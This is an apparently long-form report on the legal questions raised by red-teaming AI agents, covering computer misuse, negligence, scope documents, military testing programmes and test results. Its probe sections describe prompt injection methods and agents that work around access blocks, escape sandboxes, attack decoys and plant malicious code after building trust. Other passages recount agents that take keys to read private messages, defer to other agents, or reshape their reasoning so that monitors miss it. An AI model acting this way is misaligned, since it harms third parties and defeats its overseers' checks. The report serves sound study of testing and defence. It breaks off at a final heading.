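# Legal questions raised by adversarial red-teaming of agentic AI systems

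## Agents, red-teaming and the laws involved

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before a real attacker or an ordinary user does. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, for instance by running code, browsing the web or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Red-teamers try to make an agent do things its makers did not intend, normally before deployment. Security agencies recommend the practice, and some developers are now legally required to do it. It also carries legal risk, because an agent that misbehaves during a test can harm someone who never agreed to take part.

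### How an agent works

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces language in response to language. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists tools, outside data sources, memory and planning software as the parts surrounding the model. Permissions matter just as much, since an agent that can draft an email still needs the mailbox password to send it. People set the goals, limits and permissions, as separate guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explains, and the agent then works towards the goal over time, with little supervision, changing course as results come in.

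An agent works in a loop. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a law firm's account of its own tests, names four stages: planning, action, observation and adjustment. The model drafts a step, sends a command to a tool, receives the result as new text and uses it to draft the next step. This continues until the agent reaches the goal, stops without reaching it or hits a set limit. Agents are useful because no programmer has to write out the steps beforehand, but this also causes most of the legal problems.

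A case from Melbourne illustrates the loop. According to a BBC report that SigmaLive reposted as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a man was using OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent jobs through WhatsApp, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. In April 2026 he asked it to book gym classes, and it found a way to book them months ahead, against the gym's rules. He then brought up a class with a waiting list. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found that the gym's booking software did not check whether the person cancelling a place held it (planning). It sent a cancellation for the customer at the top of the list (action). The request went through (observation), and the agent told the man that he had moved from fourth place to third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it looked for a way to do so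 but reported that it could not (loosely, adjustment). He had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

The story rests largely on the man's own account. ABC News in Australia first reported it in August and quoted the agent's messages, but the man works in a business that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. He has since deleted his blog post and declined to talk to the BBC. The accounts also differ on a detail that could matter legally. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list, while Information Age reports that he asked whether it could, which is a weaker form of permission than an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice the day after the ABC story, describing the removal of the other customer as something the user "didn't explicitly approve",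 but the notice relies on the same news report and is not independent confirmation.

Specification gaming is a well-known pattern in which a system satisfies the goal as stated but defeats its purpose. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent told to keep a server running for as long as possible, which turns off security updates because they require a restart.

An agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The joint guidance describes a phishing email whose hidden text causes a mail-reading agent to download malicious software, even if no person falls for the email.

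Developers try to prevent both kinds of failure with safeguards: training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring what the models do. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the newest models from the leading companies will usually reject the sort of thing the gym agent did. Because they don't always do so, testers still have much to investigate.

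### From war games to software

Accounts of how red-teaming began differ slightly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts with the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. The CyberWire gives a similar account. An interview in The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate* instead traces the name to the Soviet Red Army and to Pentagon analysts in the 1960s. Both accounts could be right, since the colours could have come from Prussia and the name from the United States. In both, the organised practice took shape during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

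Computing borrowed the idea early. According to The CyberWire, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an operating system that came before Unix. Majumdar and colleagues date the National Security Agency's red teams, which tested the security of classified systems, to the 1980s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up units to challenge their own side's assumptions. By the time the term reached AI, it therefore had two meanings, imitating an enemy and questioning a plan. It reached AI late but spread quickly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year DEF CON, a hacker conference, had hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI companies for keeping the first meaning and mostly dropping the second. The companies' testers look for flaws in a finished model,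 when it is too late to ask whether anyone should have built the system that way.

In traditional cybersecurity red-teaming, legality depends mostly on authorisation. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. Without that authorisation, the same activity would be intrusion. AI researchers use the term more loosely. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires authorised experts for penetration testing, the security industry's name for a simulated break-in, but its entry on red-teaming mentions only dedicated people who search a system for weaknesses and possible misuse, so it could include people who have no permission.

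### Testing what a system does

Much of the writing on AI red-teaming, including by lawyers, still focuses on chatbots. *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the international law firm CMS, describes testers who look for prompts that make a model produce malicious output. The harms it lists are dangerous text, plagiarism and leaks of personal data, all of which are harms of content. When a chatbot produces such text in a test, the text can stay on the tester's screen.

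An agent should be tested as a whole system, including its permissions. The joint guidance gives another example. A company has an agent install security patches and, for convenience, lets it write to every part of the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting a record that investigators might need. A person testing the model alone would have seen nothing wrong in the agent's language. The failure came from combining a model that follows such requests with broad write access and no check on who was asking.

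ZwillGen reports finding such combinations repeatedly. One function lets an agent inspect files, another lets it run a limited command, and a third lets it install missing software. Each looks reasonable, but together they open a route that the product's designers never considered. The firm also found that human approval often fails to stop a serious action, because an agent can break it into steps that each look ordinary. ZwillGen offers these tests as a service and gives no counts, so its account cannot show how common the failures are. But Majumdar and colleagues make the same criticism of model-only testing from a research perspective, and the joint guidance warns that risks often come from how components interact.

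Testers usually run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems and the open internet, though sandboxes can leak. They may also reduce some of the agent's safeguards, because they learn little about what a model could do at the tenth step if it refuses at the first. Reduced safeguards make a leak more dangerous. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which agents whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced found a way out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

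### The laws, and the difficulty they share

Six bodies of law bear on this work. Computer misuse law, which in the United States is mainly the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission to access that particular machine. Contract law enforces the terms of service and testing agreements that say what a tester may do, and a tester who breaches them typically loses money or an account rather than facing the prison sentence a crime can carry. Copyright's anti-circumvention rule, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in the United States, forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, so a tester may break it without copying anything. Negligence law makes people pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and related civil wrongs cover interference with other people's property and,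 under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, defective software. AI safety statutes create duties to test and report. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as CMS explains, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The law of armed conflict limits how states may fight and requires many of them to conduct a weapons review, which examines whether they could lawfully use a new weapon or method of warfare.

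Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with human actors in mind. A court applying them looks for a person and considers what that person intended, permitted or should have foreseen. This works reasonably well for an ordinary penetration test, because the tester chooses each step and can check it against the scope document, which states what testers may touch, what they may do and when they must stop. Someone testing an agent gives it a goal and may deliberately leave the steps unspecified, because the test is meant to reveal how the agent pursues the goal. Axios observed in August 2026 that, across dozens of breaches, humans had defined the objective while the agents improvised the means.

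The gym case shows how difficult these questions are, even when only a place in a class is at stake. The user wanted to move up the list, but says he did not know how the agent would do it until it had done so. That makes it hard to say he intended to interfere with another customer's place. The booking software accepted the cancellation, and lawyers could argue over whether a missing check amounts to permission, although most people would say that an unlocked door does not. Andrew Kay of Illumio, a security company, told Information Age that the causes were the user's goal, the AI's autonomy and the broken authorisation in the booking system. An engineer can work with that list, but a judge would have to decide how much blame to assign to each cause, including the autonomy of an AI that is not a person.

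Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that an agent that breaks into a system is "just a program pursuing its objectives", in essence no different from a chess program that beats him. That is a good reason not to treat the agent as the culprit, but it does not settle how far the person who started the program is responsible for an action nobody foresaw. Negligence law is better suited to this question than criminal law because a claimant need not prove that anyone intended the harm. Each incident reported in the press also makes it harder for the next defendant to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

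According to ZwillGen, a safety instruction is not an enforceable boundary if the agent can read, reinterpret or modify it. Legally, an instruction to stay inside the test is useful evidence of what the testers intended, but weak evidence that they took enough care if they had reason to know that agents sometimes work around such instructions and added no stronger safeguard.

The legal questions arise roughly in the order of the work. A team first decides what to test for. Security teams, which work for a developer, a deployer or a civilian public body, have different aims from military teams, which work for armed forces or a defence ministry. The team then builds the test. To run it, the team needs permission covering every computer the agent may reach. This permission is hardest to get for independent testers, who neither built nor operate the system and may have no invitation from the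 developer. If the agent reaches a third party, meaning a person or organisation outside the test, prosecutors may ask whether anyone committed a crime, and the third party will want to know who pays. There may then be a duty to report the findings, and a court may later ask to see the records. Military agents raise the further question of whether a state could lawfully use them in war.

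## What security and military teams test for

The aim of a test determines how much freedom the agent gets, which computers it can reach and whether its safeguards stay on, and those choices create much of the legal risk. A team checking whether an agent has too many permissions can learn most of the answer from its own company's settings. Testing whether a model can break into a network requires letting it attack a system, so the team should first confirm which system it will attack.

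### What security teams look for

Suppose a company has an agent that reads invoices emailed by suppliers and prepares payments for the finance staff to approve. A security team could test the agent, or the model inside it, with four different aims.

A security team could look for ways an outsider can hijack the agent. Testers might send an invoice containing a hidden, false notice that the supplier has changed banks, then check whether the agent replaces the account number. This attack is called prompt injection, and testers have to send it by a route a real attacker could use, such as the inbox. The legal risk is small if the mailbox is a dummy and the supplier is invented, but it grows if the testers use live accounts, because a hijacked agent may send real money to a stranger.

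The team could also look for permissions the agent doesn't need for its job. For example, whoever installed the agent may have given it an administrator's account, so it can open payroll files and approve payments as well as prepare them. Testers can find this without provoking any misbehaviour, by listing what the agent can do, comparing the list with its job, and trying the surplus permissions on dummy data. Such a test rarely affects anyone outside the company. The legal danger comes later, if managers read the finding but leave the permissions in place, and the agent then misuses them.

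Agents sometimes overstep their instructions with no attacker involved, as the Melbourne gym agent apparently did. To check for this, testers might tell the invoice agent to clear a backlog by Friday when some invoices lack an order number. The agent should ask staff for help rather than make up the numbers. Testers have to leave some shortcuts open to see which ones the agent takes, and that makes the scope document hard to write.

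The fourth aim is to find the most dangerous thing the model can do. Testers might check whether it can find a flaw in a company network, break in and copy data without human help. Developers want to know this before release because the model may end up in thousands of agents, some of them run by criminals.

### Why some tests run with safeguards off

Majumdar and colleagues list finding the limits of a model's capabilities among the goals of model-level red-teaming. A hacking test can't show those limits if the model refuses to attack the network, because it then scores zero whether or not it could have succeeded.

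Safeguards can also fail. Users find wordings that get past refusals, and anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can retrain it to stop refusing. A developer therefore needs to know how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. A model that can't break into a network even with its safeguards off needs little protection against that misuse.

Ordinary customers never get the model with its safeguards off, so the result of testing that version overstates the risk of the product they use. This is a reason to test the model with safeguards on as well. But a good result with safeguards on can't replace the test with them off, because it could come from a weak model or from a capable one that declined. Even with safeguards off, a low score may only show that the testers didn't try very hard.

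Measuring how well an agent can attack is the security aim with the most legal risk. The team urges the agent to attack as well as it can, after removing the training that might have made it refuse, and relies on the sandbox to contain it. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a developer could argue that it did not foresee who the victim would be, but it would be harder to argue that it did not foresee an attack, since it had asked for one. Teams can lower the risk by considering each safeguard separately. They have to remove refusals, which distort the measurement, but they can usually keep a monitor that stops the agent when it contacts an unapproved computer.

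### What military teams look for

Armed forces have all of these concerns and others of their own. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes Agent Network, a project to put AI agents into command-and-control systems. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) planned to work with US Indo-Pacific Command to deploy the first targeting agents within a year.

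That office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, after a presidential order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports the department's assurance that existing programmes will continue. The new name does not mean that the systems are more capable. The change has coincided with less openness. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only two leaders and no longer includes basic details of its priorities.

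#### An enemy who deceives or tampers

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the SABER programme in March 2025 to build an exemplary red team for battlefield AI. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate it, according to DARPA's *SABER*, but they have mostly shown this under idealised conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers in the laboratory often have full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. An enemy would have neither, but could combine methods that researchers usually study separately.

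*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out two exercises for bidders. In one, an unmanned vehicle drives itself across rough ground. Its developers try to raise its average speed, and the red team tries to reduce it. In the other, a drone attempts a reconnaissance or strike mission while the red team tries to make it fail. The red team can combine physical tricks, hacking, electronic warfare (jamming or faking signals) and inputs designed to fool a model. Bastian marks eight places to attack. For example, the red team could alter the surroundings so that the system learns from misleading data, corrupt a sensor's feed, or put up a pattern that the model misreads.

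The programme's measure of the red team's effectiveness shows what it values:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 5 km/h, P is 0.25. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and a, b and c are weights that add up to one. A high R means the attack is damaging, quick and cheap. Almost any machine will fail if an enemy spends enough, so a commander needs to know the least an enemy would have to spend.

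The work is still at an early stage. Lockheed Martin received a contract worth up to $4.7 million in February 2026, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems the same month. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award in May, so its work should run into 2028.

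SABER also leaves out the kind of agent this report mostly concerns. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that language models were outside the exercises, which focus on "discriminative" AI, meaning models that sort what they sense into categories. The results may help protect a drone's vision, but they will be much less useful for an agent that reads intelligence reports and drafts orders.

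#### Reliability under pressure

A second Pentagon effort does cover language-model agents. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a standard set of testing tools under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the tools must simulate stress and failing networks and run adversarial prompts automatically. They must also allow safe audits of agents, according to Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). This was a request for bids, so it shows what the agencies want but not what they can already do.

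The agencies also want to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and to measure the people's workload. These measurements matter most when time is short. An agent may draft an evacuation plan in seconds, but if three officers have five minutes to check forty pages, they will probably approve it without reading it. Testing only the agent's accuracy would not reveal this problem.

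The army also wants agents partly for their speed. Its Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that respond to network attacks automatically. An army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would give an enemy more to attack. Even a purely defensive agent therefore needs to be tested for speed and vulnerability to hijacking together.

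#### A tendency to escalate

An accurate, secure and quick agent can still give dangerous advice. For example, an agent advising a military headquarters after a foreign ship switches off its transponder could recommend watching, warning, jamming or firing on the ship. A team testing for escalation checks whether the agent tends to choose the more forceful options, especially after several tense exchanges, and whether it recommends steps that are hard to reverse.

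Escalation is harder to judge than a slower vehicle, because experienced officers may disagree about whether a show of force would deter or provoke. Testers can run the same crisis many times and compare the agent's choices with those of human officers, but someone still has to decide how much aggression is too much. SABER's exercises measure speed and mission success, and neither DefenseScoop nor Peck mentions escalation among the MYSTIC DEPOT requirements. Classified tests may well cover it. If they don't, that is a serious gap for an organisation planning to use targeting agents.

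#### Behaviour inside legal limits

Military teams also need to know whether an agent stays within the limits set by law and by its commanders. A targeting agent might have permission to recommend vehicles as targets in one district, with a human approving each strike. Testers could place a higher-value target just outside the district, or delay the approval, and watch what the agent does.

Britain's main policy on this is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that applies to all defence projects involving AI. It ties compliance to how a system does something rather than to what it does, so the ministry can't approve a type of agent from its description. Somebody has to examine how the agent behaves and whether people keep "meaningful human control" over it.

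The directive remains in force, and the UK Ministry of Defence calls it the principal policy framework for its use of AI. But its cover note describes it as an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development, and says it will be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook to put the policy into practice. When Whittaker reviewed the handbook in *AI and Defence*, its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished. British teams therefore have a clear duty to consider legal limits, but there is little public guidance on how to test for them.

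### How the two kinds of testing differ

Security teams mostly plan for criminals, careless users or an agent that goes wrong by itself. Military teams have to plan for a hostile state that can jam signals, alter the terrain and perhaps capture equipment. SABER varies how much its attackers know about the target, from full inside knowledge to almost none, because nobody can be sure what an enemy has learned.

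Security and military teams also disagree about which failures are tolerable. A company can usually accept an agent that stops and asks for help when something looks wrong, but for a unit under fire, stopping may be the worst outcome. In SABER's ground exercise, a vehicle that slows down because its sensors give conflicting readings has lost performance, though a delivery company might call that careful driving. Refusals raise a similar problem when armed forces buy commercial models. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits can conflict with operational need and lead to a contract dispute.

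Both groups keep secrets, but for different reasons. A company wants to protect its product and avoid teaching attackers, but it can often publish a flaw once it has fixed it. People who attend SABER's exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. One reason may be that the findings can also be used to attack enemy systems. DARPA told bidders that the programme's scope included ways to attack an enemy's AI-enabled drones. A military team may therefore have a reason not to disclose a flaw it finds in a widely used component that civilians also rely on.

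Fewer people see military test results than see a company's, and some of those who should see them are overstretched. A company's findings go to the engineers who can fix the product, and sometimes to customers, regulators or the public. In the Pentagon, an independent office oversees the operational testing of weapons, and SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists it as one of SABER's partners. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that staff cuts had reduced that office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Some of the remaining staff now cover fields outside their expertise. Another Pentagon office, which oversees the responsible use of AI, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

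### Whether red-teaming has become too narrow

Majumdar and colleagues argue that a red team should look for flaws in models and also ask what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could cause a failure in real use. For example, the official who reviews a drone's test results may lack the expertise to understand them, and no attack on the drone would reveal that. The red team would start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. It would include managers and lawyers as well as engineers.

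For the invoice agent, a model-level test would find the hidden text that changes an account number. A team with a broader scope would also ask why one agent can both prepare and approve payments, whether tired staff approve everything at the end of the month, and who has the authority to switch the agent off at night.

The military programmes cover some of what surrounds the model. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that work on AI security had been "overly focused on the model", but he mostly proposes attacking more of the technical system, including the sensors, data and communications. SABER accounts for a human supervisor's decisions, and MYSTIC DEPOT would measure workload, but neither examines whether the institution will act on what the testers find.

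Majumdar and colleagues support their argument with other people's research and do not count how many red teams work this narrowly. There is also a good case for the narrow test, because testers can repeat it, automate much of it and use it to compare models. When they find a flaw this way, an engineer usually knows where to start fixing it. A developer that sells a model to thousands of companies can't inspect each one's staffing and approval rules, so the model may be the only part it can test thoroughly. Majumdar and colleagues accept that model-level tests are necessary and concede that their own proposal would require organisational change and tools that nobody has yet built.

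If the sandbox contains the agent, the narrow test also tends to be legally simpler because it involves few outsiders. A broader exercise might involve sending deceptive messages to employees or monitoring how they handle payments, which can raise questions of privacy and employment law.

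## How a test of an agent is built, run and scored

Testers first find out what the agent can access and agree in writing on what it may access during the test. They then set up a situation, put the agent in it many times and count the failures. They repeat the test because an agent may behave differently when given the same task twice. This section again uses the invoice agent as an example because its failures are easy to picture and some of them cost money.

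### Mapping the agent and writing the scope document

The map lists the agent's tools, the account each tool uses, the data the agent can read, what it stores between jobs and the steps a person must approve. The invoice agent might have a mailbox, a supplier database, the payment system and a file-reading tool that somebody added for convenience. ZwillGen reports that mapping alone often reveals permissions the agent doesn't need.

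The team uses the map to write the scope document. ZwillGen's list of contents includes test accounts, environments, limits on data, forbidden actions, stop conditions and a procedure for urgent findings. For the invoice agent, the document might allow a dummy mailbox, ten invented suppliers and a copy of the payment system with no connection to the bank. Testers would stop the run if the agent contacted an unlisted address or opened a real payroll file. If they found a flaw that criminals could already be using, they would phone the head of finance that day instead of waiting for the report. Majumdar and colleagues recommend asking everyone involved what the system must never do, because the answers often reveal unstated assumptions. The team also needs consent from the owner of any outside computer on the map.

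The wording of the scope can change what an agent does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave the Astra model simulated hacking exercises. In these exercises, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the scope did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the scope ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The outside targets were also simulated, so nobody was harmed.

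Clearer wording cut the rate from 12% to 0.4% with very little work. But that is still four runs in every thousand, so a team that relies on wording alone should expect incidents if it runs enough tests. Technical barriers can also fail. An outside partner testing Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in the sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

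### Choosing the probes

A probe is a situation built to bring out one kind of failure. Most tests of agents use some mixture of six.

#### Hidden instructions

In a test for prompt injection, the attacker's text has to arrive by a route that a real outsider could use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The attacker could alter one tool's response or a few ordinary files, but never the user's own settings. The researchers also checked whether the agent finished its real job, because an agent that ignored every email would resist this attack but be useless.

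This probe tests whether an agent can tell information from commands, and it can also test whether the user would notice an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which most scenarios required the agent both to take a harmful action and to leave it out of its final answer. In one, a user asks for urgent emails, and a hijacked agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and omits it from the summary, so the user has no reason to look further.

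#### A goal without a route

In some probes, such as the invoice agent's Friday backlog, testers set the outcome and leave the method to the agent. These probes show which shortcuts the agent takes and which of its permissions combine in ways nobody planned. They are hard to score automatically because testers can't list every wrong method in advance. Testers have to compare the whole environment before and after the run and read many of the transcripts.

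OpenAI built a set of these tests in imitation workplace software. The tasks involved vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. Its successor, Astra, did so in 3.4%.

#### A blocked route

Testers let the agent start work and then block it. OpenAI began its runs just after the agent had hit a barrier, such as an access error, and checked whether it looked for a way around. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off controls that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. The block has to be unambiguous. An agent is right to try again when a payment system times out, but it should stop and ask when the system replies that the agent lacks permission.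 Of the six probes, this one comes closest to the question in computer misuse law, because it shows what the agent does after a system refuses it access.

A honeypot, a decoy left for an attacker to find, tests the same tendency without any explicit refusal. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that also featured in the Hugging Face break-in, and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system. The assigned problem was nearly impossible, and the decoy was easier to reach but out of bounds. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI warns against reading too much into Astra's zero, because the test involved only two planted services and one kind of challenge.

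#### Conflicting instructions

Developers train models to rank instructions by source: the developer's rules come first, then the user's requests, then anything written in a web page or document. Testers give a model a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one, preferably using a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. Astra resisted 99.99% of the attacks in OpenAI's version of this test, so that version no longer distinguishes between good models.

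Two legitimate instructions can also conflict. If a manager tells the invoice agent to pay everyone by Friday and company policy forbids payment without an order number, ranking insiders against outsiders doesn't help, because both instructions come from insiders. The agent should ask. Written rules on when to ask can help a lot. When OpenAI gave the models in its workplace tests a policy on seeking confirmation, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, perhaps because its training had already taught it most of the policy.

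#### Long tasks

Some failures develop only over a long task. A tester might approve new bank details for one supplier on Monday, then check on Thursday whether the agent treats that approval as permission to change another supplier's details. Long tasks also show whether an agent trusts a false note in its own memory or splits a serious action into steps that each look harmless.

Multi-turn tests are expensive to run and hard to repeat, and some of the largest experiments do not use them. Dziemian and colleagues gave the agent a single turn, in which it could use several tools. The UK institute's simulated hacking exercises suggest that a single-turn test could miss attacks that begin with harmless behaviour. In some runs, Astra made honest contributions to an open-source project to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted.

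#### Several agents together

An agent may refuse an outsider's order but accept the same order from another agent. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in an environment with a message board. Posts that appeared to come from other agents encouraged the models to disclose private information or approve improper access. One model, Sol, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Another, Astra, engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They also exclude communication between agents working for the same user, which OpenAI had noticed in internal testing.

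### Running, recording and grading the trials

Each probe needs many runs, with the environment reset between them so that changes made in one run don't affect the next. Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. So if a developer tries a reported attack once and it fails, that doesn't show the tester was wrong.

ZwillGen keeps the prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps, logs, configuration changes and screenshots, and notes each change in the agent's strategy. Engineers need these records to reproduce a failure, and a court may later want them. Tool calls are the strongest evidence because they show what the agent did. The agent's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, is weaker evidence of why the agent did it. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was often short and left out what a monitor would need. Astra could also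 change its reasoning when asked. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, word fragments), it followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

The testers then need a way to decide which runs failed. A program can check whether money left an account, but it can't easily judge whether a summary misled the user. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the agent's action and a language model to score its final answer from 0 to 10. They based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions, and a different mark would have changed the totals. People still need to check surprising results. Wallace and colleagues reran a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6 and recorded one success, which turned out on inspection to be a grading mistake.

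Failures also differ in severity, which OpenAI grades from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor raised 34 level 3 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, and no level 4 flags for either. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user had plainly authorised debugging, but lawyers could argue about whether that authorisation covered taking the key.

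### What the large experiments found

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes what was then the largest public attempt to measure it for agents, a competition held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with 22 models, 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. Each scenario gave an agent simulated tools and a policy to follow. In one, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and competitors tried to make it buy a gun. AI judges gave quick decisions, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

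Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks typed directly to the agent worked 5.7% of the time, while attacks hidden in material it read worked 27.1% of the time. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% and 36.8%. This puts agents like the invoice reader at particular risk, because their job is to open material from strangers. Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. These attacks had already worked somewhere, so the figures apply to a well-prepared attacker.

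An agent tested only with existing attacks, and not with attacks developed for its model, can look safer than it is. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a free set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and British testers then developed attacks for that model on some of the office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments.

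CAISI also tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. Getting an agent to run a malicious program was both easy and very damaging, so that attack deserves attention before an easier one that only sends a harmless email.

Newer models resist attacks much better. In a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always more resistant, so a buyer can't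 infer a model's security from its capability.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. If a company replaces its model after an incident, the same attack may therefore work on the new one, especially if the old model was stronger.

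Anyone quoting a success rate should say whether it is a share of attempts or of submissions, because competitors could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Both figures are correct, but a lawyer could make the same agent sound four times as dangerous by quoting the second.

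The results for Astra in September 2026 raise a similar problem, because two tests used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts. In OpenAI's internal tests of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, counting each attempt separately. An outside test used 1,810 attacks selected from the 2026 competitions run by Gray Swan, the security company that also ran both earlier competitions. In that test, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol.

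### Two calculations

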